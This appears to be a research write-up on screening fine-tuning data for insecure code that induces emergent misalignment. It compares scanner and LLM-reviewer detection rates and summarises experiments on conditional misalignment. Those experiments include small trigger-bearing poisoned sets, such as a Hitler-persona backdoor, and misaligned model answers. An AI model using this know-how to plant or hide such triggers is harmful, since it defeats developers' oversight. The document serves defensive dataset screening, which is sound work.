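One baseline set may not be enough. *SecDrift*'s generic prompts produced ordinary model-written code with a flag rate of 14.0% with the configuration task and 3.8% without it. In a dataset with thousands of examples, that difference is far larger than sampling error, so an alarm that allowed only for sampling error would go off on ordinary code. A screener who can't reuse the requests should scan several ordinary datasets of the same kind and set the threshold above the range of their flag rates.

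## What would a scan of the inducing dataset be expected to show?

A scanner would probably flag between a third and two thirds of the 6,000 insecure completions, and a smaller share of the 6,000 accompanying secure ones. This estimate comes from other collections of Python, because nobody appears to have published a scan of either set. If most of the flaws are missing checks, the share of insecure completions flagged could be closer to 5%.

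Researchers have usually examined the code that models write after fine-tuning rather than the training set itself. Tan and colleagues reused both sets and had GPT-4o score the resulting models' code from 0 (totally secure) to 100 (totally insecure). In *Emergent (Mis)Alignment*, Naik, Rao and colleagues trained a code model on about 3,000 examples of their own, covering 47 types of flaw, and checked its output with commercial scanners. *SoK* (2025) ran Bandit and Pylint, a general Python checker, on programs written by models fine-tuned on online comments, some of them toxic. None of these results gives a flag rate for the training data, because a model may pick up some flaws more readily than others.

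### Filtering the 6,000 completions

If all 6,000 completions in the inducing dataset are insecure, a filter with recall *r* would remove 6,000*r* of them. If its false-positive rate is *f*, the same filter would remove 6,000*f* examples from a dataset of 6,000 secure completions. The table applies rates from three studies.

| Source of the rates | Recall | Insecure removed | Insecure remaining | False-positive rate | Sound examples lost |
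|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GPT-4o's hand-labelled programs | 34% | 2,040 | 3,960 | about 11% | 660 |
| Semgrep, the same programs | 54% | 3,240 | 2,760 | about 31% | 1,860 |
| Semgrep, paired training samples | 62% | 3,720 | 2,280 | about 22% | 1,320 |
| Semgrep or Bandit, SecEvalPlus | about 5% | 300 | 5,700 | about 2% | 120 |

The first two rows use the rates from Firouzi and Ghafari, and the last uses those from Lunghi and colleagues. (The 2% is for DeepSeek's programs and rests on about three flagged ones, so it is very rough.)

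The third row comes from an experiment that resembles this problem more closely. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Cristina Improta assembled a training set of 1,200 Python samples and replaced secure samples with insecure versions of the same code, 60 at a time. She ran Semgrep on the whole set after each step. When every sample was secure, Semgrep flagged 91 of them. After she had replaced 240, it flagged 149 of the insecure versions and 38 of the 960 remaining secure samples.

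The other 53 of the original 91 false alarms must therefore have been on the 240 secure samples that she replaced. Semgrep flagged 62% of the insecure versions, 22% of the secure samples they replaced, and 4% of the remaining secure code. It probably flagged the replaced samples much more often than the other secure code because they perform the same risky operations as the insecure versions, such as running a command or loading a stored object.

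Improta's 62% recall is close to the 54% that Firouzi and Ghafari found for Semgrep, but the two results aren't independent, because both studies drew on the SecurityEval and LLMSecEval benchmarks. Improta's samples also average only about 50 tokens of code, and a short snippet written to illustrate one flaw is probably easier to flag than a small web application.

Under any of these assumptions, a filter would leave at least 2,000 examples, all of them insecure.

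### When only a few examples are insecure

A screener is more likely to meet insecure code mixed into a larger collection, and then has to know how far to trust each flag. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged program is insecure:

P(insecure | flagged) = P(flagged | insecure) × P(insecure) / P(flagged)

This is the earlier formula for precision in different notation. It is easier to use with odds:

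odds after a flag = odds before × *r*/*f*

A CodeQL flag multiplies the odds that an example is insecure by 0.34/0.11, or about 3.1. A Semgrep flag multiplies them by 0.54/0.31, or about 1.7. If 5% of a dataset is insecure, the odds for a randomly chosen example are 1 to 19. A CodeQL flag raises those odds to 3.1 to 19, a probability of about 14%. A Semgrep flag raises them to 1.7 to 19, a probability of about 8%.

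In a dataset of 6,000 examples with 300 insecure ones, CodeQL would flag 102 of the insecure examples and 627 of the sound ones. Deleting everything it flagged would reduce the insecure share from 5% to 3.8%. Semgrep would flag 162 insecure examples and 1,767 sound ones. Deleting those would reduce the share to 3.4% but would also remove almost a third of the sound examples.

Improta's scan did better. Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 insecure samples, which made up 5% of the total, and wrongly flagged 80 sound ones, so 30% of its flags were right. Its recall was only slightly higher than in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, but its false-positive rate was 7% instead of 31%. When insecure code is rare, precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate because most of the code scanned is sound.

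Precision rose to 80% when 20% of her samples were insecure. Most of that rise would have happened with any scanner of the same accuracy, because there was more insecure code to find. The design also raised precision, because each replacement removed a secure counterpart, the kind of code that Semgrep wrongly flagged most often. False alarms fell from 80 to 38. If Semgrep's false-positive rate had stayed at 7.6%, its rate on the fully secure set, precision would have reached about 67%.

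### Comparing two flag rates

A dataset alarm only has to determine whether the suspicious dataset's flag rate is higher than the baseline. The standard method is a two-proportion test. Suppose a screener scans *n* examples from each dataset and finds flag rates of *a* and *b*, with an average of *m*. The test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect if the true rates were equal:

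*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

If *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the result is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. With 100 examples from each dataset and CodeQL's rates of 34% and 11%, *z* is about 3.9.

A screener can also calculate how many examples to scan. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (a power of 80%), each dataset must supply about

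*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the rates the screener expects. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power.

For CodeQL's 34% and 11%, about 50 examples from each dataset are enough. Semgrep needs about 70, because its rates of 54% and 31% are equally far apart but vary more from sample to sample. Diluting the insecure code makes the task much harder:

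| Insecure share of the suspicious dataset | Expected CodeQL flag rate | Examples needed from each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | about 50 |
| 25% | 16.8% | about 560 |
| 10% | 13.3% | about 3,200 |
| 5% | 12.2% | about 12,000 |

The baseline is 11% in every row. Halving the insecure share halves the difference between the rates, which roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. At an insecure share of 5%, the test needs twice as many examples as the inducing dataset contains. With 6,000 examples from each side, the test could reliably detect an insecure share of about 7% or more.

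For comparison, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that misalignment appeared in its tests once the share of bad examples in a 6,000-example mix reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. A warning sign inside the model appeared at 5%.

Improta's counts allow a rough check on real data. Semgrep flagged 7.6% of her 1,200 samples when all were secure, 9.6% when 5% were insecure and 11.3% when 10% were. Comparing each mixed set with the secure one gives *z* of about 1.7 at 5% and 3.1 at 10%, so the alarm would have missed the smaller contamination and caught the larger. (Her sets share most of their samples, whereas the test assumes separate ones, so these values only indicate what a screener with an independent baseline might see.)

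*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses scanner flags to test whole batches, though it looks for attacks on batches of prompts rather than training sets. Its baselines include Bandit and Semgrep, which each give every item a yes-or-no flag, and it feeds these flags into the same statistical procedure as its own detector. The Semgrep rules are public ones for Flask and Django web applications and were not tuned to the attack. Someone screening an unfamiliar dataset would need similarly general rules.

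### Why scanning more examples doesn't solve the problem

A developer with a large code collection could easily find 12,000 examples. But sound datasets differ in their flag rates, and the calculation assumes they don't. Suppose two ordinary datasets have true flag rates of 11% and 13%, only because the second contains more programs that run shell commands. With 12,000 examples from each, *z* would be about 4.8, which would set off a false alarm, and scanning more examples would make that false alarm more certain.

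At CodeQL's rates, 5% insecure code changes a dataset's flag rate by only 1.2 percentage points. A different mix of tasks could change it by more. In *SecDrift*, every flag on ordinary model-written code fell into one of three categories of flaw, so a dataset with more tasks prone to those flaws would have a higher flag rate.

The twins made up a fifth of Improta's fully secure set. Semgrep flagged 22% of them and 4% of the other samples, for an overall rate of 7.6%. If the twins had made up 30% of the set, the overall rate would have risen to about 9.4% without any insecure samples. That increase is nearly as large as the one she produced by making 5% of the samples insecure.

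A more realistic test would allow for variation between ordinary datasets. If their true flag rates have a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of a measured rate is about

*b*(1 − *b*)/*n* + *s*²

Scanning more examples shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose *s* is 3 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. Even with unlimited examples and a precisely known average baseline, a dataset would have to exceed that average by about 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 points to have an 80% chance of triggering the alarm. At CodeQL's rates, about 37% of the dataset's code would have to be insecure. The undiluted inducing dataset would still stand out, because its expected rate is 23 points above the baseline.

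A scan could fail to raise an alarm even on a dataset containing only insecure code if the scanner flags such code at nearly the same rate as secure code. On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged 4.2% of DeepSeek's insecure programs and about 2.3% of its secure ones. About 1,400 examples of each would be enough to detect that difference, but it is small enough that a slightly different mix of tasks could hide it. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged exploitable applications slightly less often than secure ones, so its overall flag rate would not help identify insecure data.

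### How the mix of flaws changes the answer

A scanner's recall on a dataset is the average of its recall on each type of flaw, weighted by how common each type is. The calculation below uses three invented mixes of flaws. It divides the flaws into three groups and assigns each group a recall that roughly fits earlier results. Visibly dangerous code, such as `eval` on user input, gets 80%, the low end of the range on RiskyPy. Flaws that depend on where data flows, such as cross-site scripting, get 40%, about what Bandit and CodeQL achieved on Gu and colleagues' synthetic programs. Missing checks and faulty logic get 5%, as on SecEvalPlus.

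| Visibly dangerous | Data flow | Missing checks and logic | Overall recall | Insecure examples remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 60.5% | 2,370 |
| One third | One third | One third | about 42% | 3,500 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 23% | 4,620 |

The same scanner would leave almost twice as many insecure examples in the last mix as in the first. The choice of scanner matters less: at the hand-labelled rates, CodeQL would leave about 1.4 times as many insecure examples as Semgrep.

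Published examples from the inducing dataset suggest that it contains a mixture of all three groups. The copied file's permissions are visibly dangerous, the cross-site scripting flaw in the profile form depends on data flow, and the webhook's hostname pattern is a faulty check. Bandit should flag two of these three examples. It should flag the copied file for its actual flaw, but the webhook only because the request has no timeout in the version that Li and colleagues print.

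The three examples that researchers chose to print are far too few to estimate the proportion of each type of flaw. The test prompts are mostly for Flask applications, which suggests many web flaws, including SQL injection wherever the programs use a database. Evidence from ordinary web code supports this. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, cross-site scripting was the most common of 22 types of flaw that scanners reported in Python from public repositories, with 7,695 of 42,753 findings (18%). Hard-coded passwords and keys made up another 6%. These counts came from scanners, so they under-represent the types of flaw that scanners usually miss.

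Scanners also flag about half of a large, mixed set of flaws. Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701 of the 1,355 security-related Python samples that Pourleyli and colleagues scanned, or 52%. Some of the flagged samples may be sound, so this is a flag rate rather than recall. The samples came from three collections, and the share of unflagged samples that proved exploitable differed significantly between them, so the figure depends on the mix of samples.

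The alarm also depends on whether the secure version of a program still contains the code that triggers the alert. On RiskyPy it often does, because the task itself requires a risky operation. But the file-copying task didn't require changing permissions, so a secure reply would have no permissions call for Bandit to flag. If many of the insecure completions add something dangerous that the user didn't need, the gap between the two sets could be wider than the 23 points in the calculations above.

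Anyone with both sets could replace these estimates with a direct measurement. Sorting 100 randomly chosen completions by hand would give each group's share to within about ten percentage points, but running a scanner on all 12,000 programs would probably take less work.

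## Can language-model review make up for what scanners miss?

A language model can review every training example or only those that a scanner has flagged. If it reviews only flagged examples, it will never read a program that the scanner misses, such as the earlier route that lets anyone delete a user's account. A model that reviews every example might detect that this route never checks who sent the request.

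Checking alerts therefore can't raise recall. Write *r* and *f* for the scanner's recall and false-positive rate, as before, *k* for the share of correct alerts that the model keeps, and *m* for the share of false alarms that it also keeps. Then

combined recall = *rk*

combined false-positive rate = *fm*

Semgrep's recall was 54% on Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-labelled programs, so even a perfect checker would leave the combined recall at 54%. On SecEvalPlus, the combined recall would be about 5%. The benefit comes from *m*, since a checker that dismisses most false alarms makes the remaining flags much more likely to be correct.

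Even a model that judges alerts well can lower recall. Bandit flags the webhook program only because its request has no timeout. A model could reasonably dismiss that alert as minor, and the program would then pass the screen despite its flawed hostname pattern, unless the model also noticed the pattern.

### Judging every example

A screener could score the inducing dataset with the 0-to-100 insecurity rubric that Tan and colleagues used on their models' code. They gave GPT-4o both the coding request and the reply, and told it to ignore code that is merely incorrect or badly written. The score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigns to each.

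They don't appear to have compared these scores with human labels or working exploits. The judge did rate models trained on the insecure set as highly insecure on similar coding prompts, but an overly suspicious judge would rate most code that way. The judge's prompt may encourage such suspicion, because it stresses not missing any harmful cases. The judge that Lunghi and colleagues used on RiskyPy had a human check, though a weak one.

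A screener could test the rubric on the secure examples that accompany the inducing dataset. Filtering individual examples would require a cutoff score, while an alarm for whole datasets could compare the average scores of two datasets.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) provides better evidence on how other model judges compare with scanners. The study tested three models and three scanners on ten small C# projects containing 63 flaws. Each project was about 3,000 to 5,300 characters long, so a model could read it in full. The study averages precision and recall over the ten projects, while the last two columns of the table pool the findings across projects using the study's counts.

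| Tool | Average precision | Average recall | Pooled precision | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 56.7% | 18.7% | 87% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 62.5% | 28.4% | 81% | 33% |
| Snyk Code | 68.6% | 52.3% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 74% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 78.3% | 78.3% | 79% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.3% | 84.7% | 74% | 83% |

The language models found far more flaws than the scanners, whether the results were averaged across projects or pooled. The models' higher average precision is mostly an artefact of counting a scanner's precision as zero on any project where it reported nothing. With the findings pooled, SonarQube and CodeQL were more precise than any of the models.

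Every project contained at least one flaw, so the study can't show how often a model would flag a sound program. The models also made mistakes that scanners avoid. Some reported current library versions as outdated, and all three named the right file but the wrong location within it. A screener who joins completions to their templates would have trouble using these locations to tell the assistant's flaws from the template's.

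### The 190 Python functions

Wang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python*, did include code that was not vulnerable. They examined 190 functions from six popular projects, including Django, Flask and PyTorch, for command injection vulnerabilities. Bandit flagged 186 of the functions. The researchers judged 82 vulnerable and 106 not vulnerable, and could not determine the status of the other two. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their counts.

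| Reviewer | Vulnerable functions flagged | Recall | Sound functions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 81 | 98.8% | 103 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 89.0% | 81 | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 81.7% | 31 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 80.5% | 63 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56 | 68.3% | 26 | 25% |

Bandit's result looks worse than it would on ordinary code, because the researchers selected only functions containing calls that can lead to command injection, such as `eval` and `subprocess.run`. Bandit has rules for many of these calls and flagged almost every function, so the study is more useful as a test of whether GPT-4 can check Bandit's alerts. GPT-4 correctly cleared 75 of the 106 safe functions but wrongly cleared 15 of the 82 vulnerable ones.

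The labels are somewhat doubtful. GPT-4 wrote the security tests for the functions it had flagged, and only 55 of its 100 tests ran without changes. Nine of its 15 misses involved a command passed to `subprocess` as a list. Python doesn't normally send such a list through a shell, so the danger depends on how much of the list an attacker controls.

GPT-4o, which Tan and colleagues also used as their judge, flagged 59% of the secure functions. The prompt was different from theirs, but the result is another reason to test their rubric on secure code before relying on it.

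### Newer models and missing checks

All of these models are now old. CREED, a more recent system described in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), looks for the kinds of flaws that scanners tend to miss. It has a model list the assumptions a function's developer seems to have made, then judge whether each one is reasonable and when it would fail.

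One of their examples is a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, to hide who has an account. But it hashes the password only if the user exists, so an attacker may still tell the two cases apart by how long the reply takes. In another, a function checks that a payment belongs to the right website before cancelling it, but doesn't check that it belongs to the person making the request. This missing authorization check is much like the one in the account-deletion route.

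CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent flaws in ten programming languages, including 15 of the 21 that no general static-analysis pattern could express. This is good evidence that a model can find flaws that Bandit and Semgrep cannot.

It also produced 7.9 reports for every known flaw it explained, or about six per function. Some of the other reports may describe real flaws, but a filter that deleted every program with a report would probably delete nearly everything. The researchers could pick out the matching report because they knew which flaw they were looking for, but a screener would have to judge every report.

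Asking a model to label code either "vulnerable" or "safe" avoids the long list of reports, but the model can still get many labels wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models 187 C and C++ functions in vulnerable and patched versions. Without reasoning enabled, DeepSeek's smaller model flagged 45% of the vulnerable versions and about 27% of the patched ones. Reasoning mainly made it more likely to flag code whether or not it was vulnerable, raising those rates to 78% and 64%.

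Telling a vulnerable function from its patched version is hard, and the model was given each function without the rest of its project. Even so, the model's results for the two versions differed by no more than the 23 percentage points that Semgrep and CodeQL achieved on Firouzi and Ghafari's Python programs.

### Checking the scanner's alerts

A model that checks an alert has a narrower question, and can often answer it by following the code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program stores a visitor's input and a fixed value in the same table, then builds a system command from the fixed value. CodeQL and Semgrep both report command injection, the same kind of false alarm as with the tainted array earlier, but a reader can see that the program retrieves the harmless fixed value.

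The example comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are not. Of the programs that are not vulnerable, 98.3% were flagged by at least one of four scanners. The researchers passed the alerts to three agents, programs that let a model open files and run commands over several steps, and tried each agent with three models.

The best combination was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. It reduced the false-positive rate from 98.3% to 6.3%, removing about 94% of the false alarms. It also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it checked (22%), and these losses were very uneven:

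| Type of flaw | Vulnerable programs wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| OS command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The agent's review would suit the inducing dataset if most of the dataset's flaws are web injection flaws, as its many Flask programs suggest. It would be a poor check for badly stored passwords, because the agent often treated weak cryptography as a departure from best practice instead of a vulnerability.

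Some of the remaining false alarms may not have been mistakes from a screener's point of view. In the weak-cryptography cases the researchers examined, agents often kept an alert because they found a different problem, such as a program that shows its internal error details to visitors. The benchmark counts these alerts as false alarms because it scores only one type of flaw per program.

Results on real projects depended heavily on the model. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from Java projects and judged 31 to be false alarms. One person assigned nearly all the labels. With GPT-5, the agent OpenHands dismissed 28 of the 30 false alarms it finished checking, but also 12 of 18 real flaws. With DeepSeek Chat, it kept every real flaw but dismissed only 12 of the 31 false alarms. Aider with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 23 of 30 false alarms and 4 of 19 real flaws.

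SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, removing 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissing one of 28 real flaws. When the researchers stopped it from reading other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, mainly because it often could not reach a verdict.

A training example usually comes with no other files for an agent to read, so an agent may have little advantage over a single prompt containing the whole program. On the OWASP Benchmark, single prompts still reduced the false-positive rate to between 11.2% and 23.0%, depending on the model. DeepSeek Chat did better with a single prompt than with any of the agents.

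### When the model trusts the scanner

A model that checks alerts also has to recognise when the scanner is wrong. Liu and Gao tested this by adding notes from a static analyser to the functions they asked models to audit. Some notes were true. Others falsely reported that a safety check was present or missing. One false note described line 12 as a test for a negative number, when the line only returned an error code. A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the function.

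True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. False notes hurt performance substantially. DeepSeek's smaller model, without reasoning, found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given notes that falsely described those operations as safe. Four of seven newer models lost between 13 and 19 points.

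False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The same DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67% of patched functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. When told that a check was missing, the model tended to look for it and find it, but it was much less likely to dispute a claim that the code was safe.

This is mostly good news for alert checking, where the model's task is to question a claim that something is wrong. The danger comes from adding reassuring scanner results to the prompt, such as telling the model that Bandit found nothing in the programs it is about to review. Liu and Gao used more specific notes than that, but they cite another study in which prior verdicts such as "marked SAFE" influenced all eight models tested, so it would be safer to leave Bandit's result out.

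Telling the model to be sceptical doesn't reliably help. The best instruction of this kind initially raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points, but it failed on new functions. Having the model check each note in a separate step, and then showing it which notes were wrong, recovered 12 points of accuracy on 300 new pairs of functions. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

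### What it would cost to review 6,000 examples

Scanning is cheap but not always quick. In Gnieciak and Szandala's test, CodeQL took an average of 197 seconds per project, compared with 21 for Snyk Code and 8 for GPT-4.1. At that rate, CodeQL would take about two weeks to scan 6,000 examples separately. But its time varied little between projects, so most of it was probably start-up, and scanning the examples together should be much faster.

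Direct judging costs little if the model returns only a score. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. If the rubric, request and reply total 1,000 tokens per example, scoring 6,000 examples would cost about $12 at GPT-4.1's 2025 price of $2 per million input tokens. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each example, at $8 per million output tokens, the total would be about $60. GPT-4 cost $14.19 for the 190 functions, including the security tests it wrote. At that rate, 6,000 examples would cost about $450.

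Xiong and Zhang report that the average cost of checking alerts ranged from $0.0028 per program, for Aider with DeepSeek Chat, to $0.19, for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. Their most accurate combination on the OWASP Benchmark cost $0.15.

Paying a person to review what is left is usually the larger expense. The table uses the earlier mix of 300 insecure programs among 6,000, Semgrep's rates from Firouzi and Ghafari, and the checking and judging rates from the studies above.

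| Arrangement | Model cost | Programs left for a person | Insecure programs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep alone | None | 1,929 | 162 |
| Semgrep, then SWE-agent (OWASP rates) | about $290 | about 240 | about 126 |
| Semgrep, then Aider (real Java alerts) | about $90 | about 540 | about 128 |
| GPT-4 judges every example | about $450 | about 1,910 | about 245 |

The GPT-4 row probably overstates false alarms, because its rates come from functions chosen for their risky calls. Judging the code directly, GPT-4 would find 245 of the 300 insecure examples, while neither arrangement that starts with Semgrep could find more than 162.

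The person who labelled the Java alerts took about 20 hours to label 48 of them, or 25 minutes each. Short training examples should be quicker. At five minutes each, the 1,929 programs Semgrep flagged would take about 160 hours, and the 240 left after SWE-agent's review would take 20.

Having an agent check the scanner's alerts could considerably improve a dataset alarm, which doesn't need a person to review individual programs. At SWE-agent's OWASP rates, Semgrep's recall would fall from 54% to about 42%, but its false-positive rate would fall from 31% to about 2%, so the gap between the two would grow from 23 percentage points to 40. By the earlier formula, detecting a dataset that is 5% insecure would then take about 1,100 examples from each dataset instead of about 26,000. The agent would have to check roughly 700 flagged programs, which would cost about $110.

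That calculation assumes the agent does as well on Python training examples as on small Java test programs. At Aider's rates on real Java alerts, the screener would need about 3,700 examples from each dataset.

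## Would removing flagged code remove the risk of misalignment?

Whether insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned depends partly on the user's request, which a code scanner does not examine. The original experiment on emergent misalignment had two control datasets, which Dubiński and colleagues describe and reuse. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure code but changes the requests so that users explicitly ask for it and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Models trained on either dataset showed no broad misalignment in the original tests.

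A scanner would raise the same alerts on the teaching set as on the inducing dataset, because the assistant's code is the same in both. A filter based on those alerts would delete the same replies from both sets, even though only the inducing dataset caused broad misalignment. Someone has to read the requests to tell the two sets apart, and a sample of a few dozen should be enough.

The teaching context doesn't protect every model completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching set and asked it the eight open-ended questions from the original study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Almost none of its answers were misaligned. When they put each question inside a message about preparing class materials, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned across seven training runs. One model, asked about gender roles this way, answered that women belong in the kitchen.

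GPT-4.1 models trained on the secure control set gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the class message alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching set, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the class version. A screener who clears a flagged dataset because the users in it asked for flaws should still test the finished model on prompts that resemble the training requests.

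### Hidden harm or similar prompts?

Betley and colleagues explained the result of the teaching control by the assistant's apparent intentions. An assistant that gives insecure code to a teacher who asked for it could be well-meaning. An assistant that slips a flaw into ordinary code without a warning looks malicious, and a model trained to write such replies may learn the malice too. On this account, training on insecure code causes broad misalignment only if the flaws are undisclosed.

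Li and colleagues, who printed the webhook example, think researchers rely too much on the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. They argue that a fine-tuned model generalises from its training data in a predictable way, and misbehaves most on prompts that resemble that data. To measure resemblance, they ran each prompt through the model before fine-tuning and recorded its activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. If *h* is the list of activations for a test prompt and *c* is the average for the training prompts, the distance between them is

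distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so similar prompts have a distance near 0. The distance was measured for 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model could plausibly give harmful answers to them. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with about −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

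The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, and they report the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. GPT-5.4's scores also correlated only at about 0.6 with human scores. However, the pattern appeared across many layers, and it was absent or inconsistent when they told untrained models to act evil.

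The distance between training prompts and test questions can't explain why insecure code causes misalignment. The secure control set uses the same requests as the inducing dataset, so its prompts are just as close to every test question, yet it causes no misalignment. Distance is more useful for explaining where the misbehaviour appears. For example, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to questions about a class, which resembled the requests in the teaching set. Both accounts could be right, with undisclosed harm determining whether a model learns to misbehave and similarity affecting which prompts bring it out.

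Li and colleagues also tested whether the format of the data matters. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as Python functions, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, but the paper is unclear about whether it fell for insecure code. Li and colleagues write in the introduction that advice induces more misalignment than code, but in the results they describe a drop for every dataset, including the one rewritten from code into advice. If misalignment did fall for that dataset, similarity to the test questions can't explain it, because advice should resemble those questions more than code does.

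One of the rewritten replies is a two-line Python function that takes no input and returns a fixed sentence expressing a fondness for badly tuned recorder music. The function has no security flaw, so no scanner should flag it, but it comes from a dataset that can cause emergent misalignment in its original chat format. Li and colleagues report that earlier work also found bad medical, financial and sports advice induced misalignment more effectively than insecure code did. A scanner that caught every vulnerability would still pass all of these datasets.

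### How much insecure code is enough?

Filtering would still be useful if a small remainder of insecure code were harmless. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing the inducing dataset with ordinary chat in different proportions and fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix. They then asked the eight standard questions, which are unrelated to programming, once with no special instructions and once with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

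| Insecure share of the mix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, Python-string format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The standard test detected almost none of the misalignment, even when nine tenths of the training data was insecure code. The model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment.

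The average rate of misaligned answers rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some individual questions does not. When GPT-4o was offered one wish, for example, misaligned answers sometimes became less common as the share increased. Extra training runs confirmed that this was more than noise. A test with only one or two questions could therefore suggest that adding insecure code makes a model safer.

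The chat examples may hide the problem because they closely resemble the standard questions. The model can learn to behave normally in conversation and still misbehave when a prompt looks like a coding task. This leaves some doubt about what would happen with a collection whose benign examples are also code, the kind a scanner would usually screen.

An experiment with recipes comes closer to that case, because its good and bad examples have the same form. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient and safe recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It scored the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy,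 so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

Very few examples can be enough to cause misaligned behaviour that appears only under a specific condition. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on a set with 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. The prompts in all 90 included a request for an unusual answer format. When later prompts included the same request, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions, but it behaved normally when they didn't.

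This dataset shows that bad examples making up about 3% of a dataset can have a broad effect if they share a distinctive feature. It contained no insecure code and was repeated seven times in training, so 90 is not an estimate of how many insecure programs would be dangerous.

A developer who discovers the insecure code after training can still reduce the damage. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. With the Python-string format, misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, compared with 22% or more in the mixes above. Training on chat afterwards worked much better than mixing it in, but it didn't remove the effect entirely.

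### What a filter would leave behind

At the detection rates measured on other code, a filter would leave at least 2,000 of the inducing dataset's 6,000 examples, all of them insecure. Suppose instead that a dataset mixes 900 insecure programs with 100 ordinary chats, and a scanner catches 54% of the insecure programs, as Semgrep did on hand-labelled code. The remaining 414 insecure programs would still make up 81% of the data. The scanner would have to catch about 97% of the 900 to bring the insecure share down to 20%. Even then, judging by the mixes above, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in the Python-string format would fall only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

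This calculation assumes that the share of insecure examples matters more than their number, which those experiments don't show. A model trained on 25 insecure programs might well be less affected than one trained on thousands, even if the share was the same.

A raw count of flaws gives each one equal weight, but the ones a scanner misses may have a different effect. If a model learns malice from flaws that look deliberate, the visibly dangerous code that scanners catch best may cause most of the misalignment, and removing it could help more than the count suggests. Many of the remaining flaws would be omissions that careless programmers also make.

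Filtering could plausibly remove the clumsy examples and keep the most harmful ones. A hostname check that looks like a safeguard but lets attackers through may suggest deception more strongly than a careless call to `eval`. This also depends on whether the model represents the flaw as a flaw, since it could hardly infer malice otherwise.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could scan the 6,000 programs, draw equal numbers of flagged and unflagged ones, and fine-tune a separate model on each group. They would need to match the two groups by type of task, because flagged programs might contain more database code. They would also need to test both models with code-like prompts, since the standard questions might not reveal a difference.

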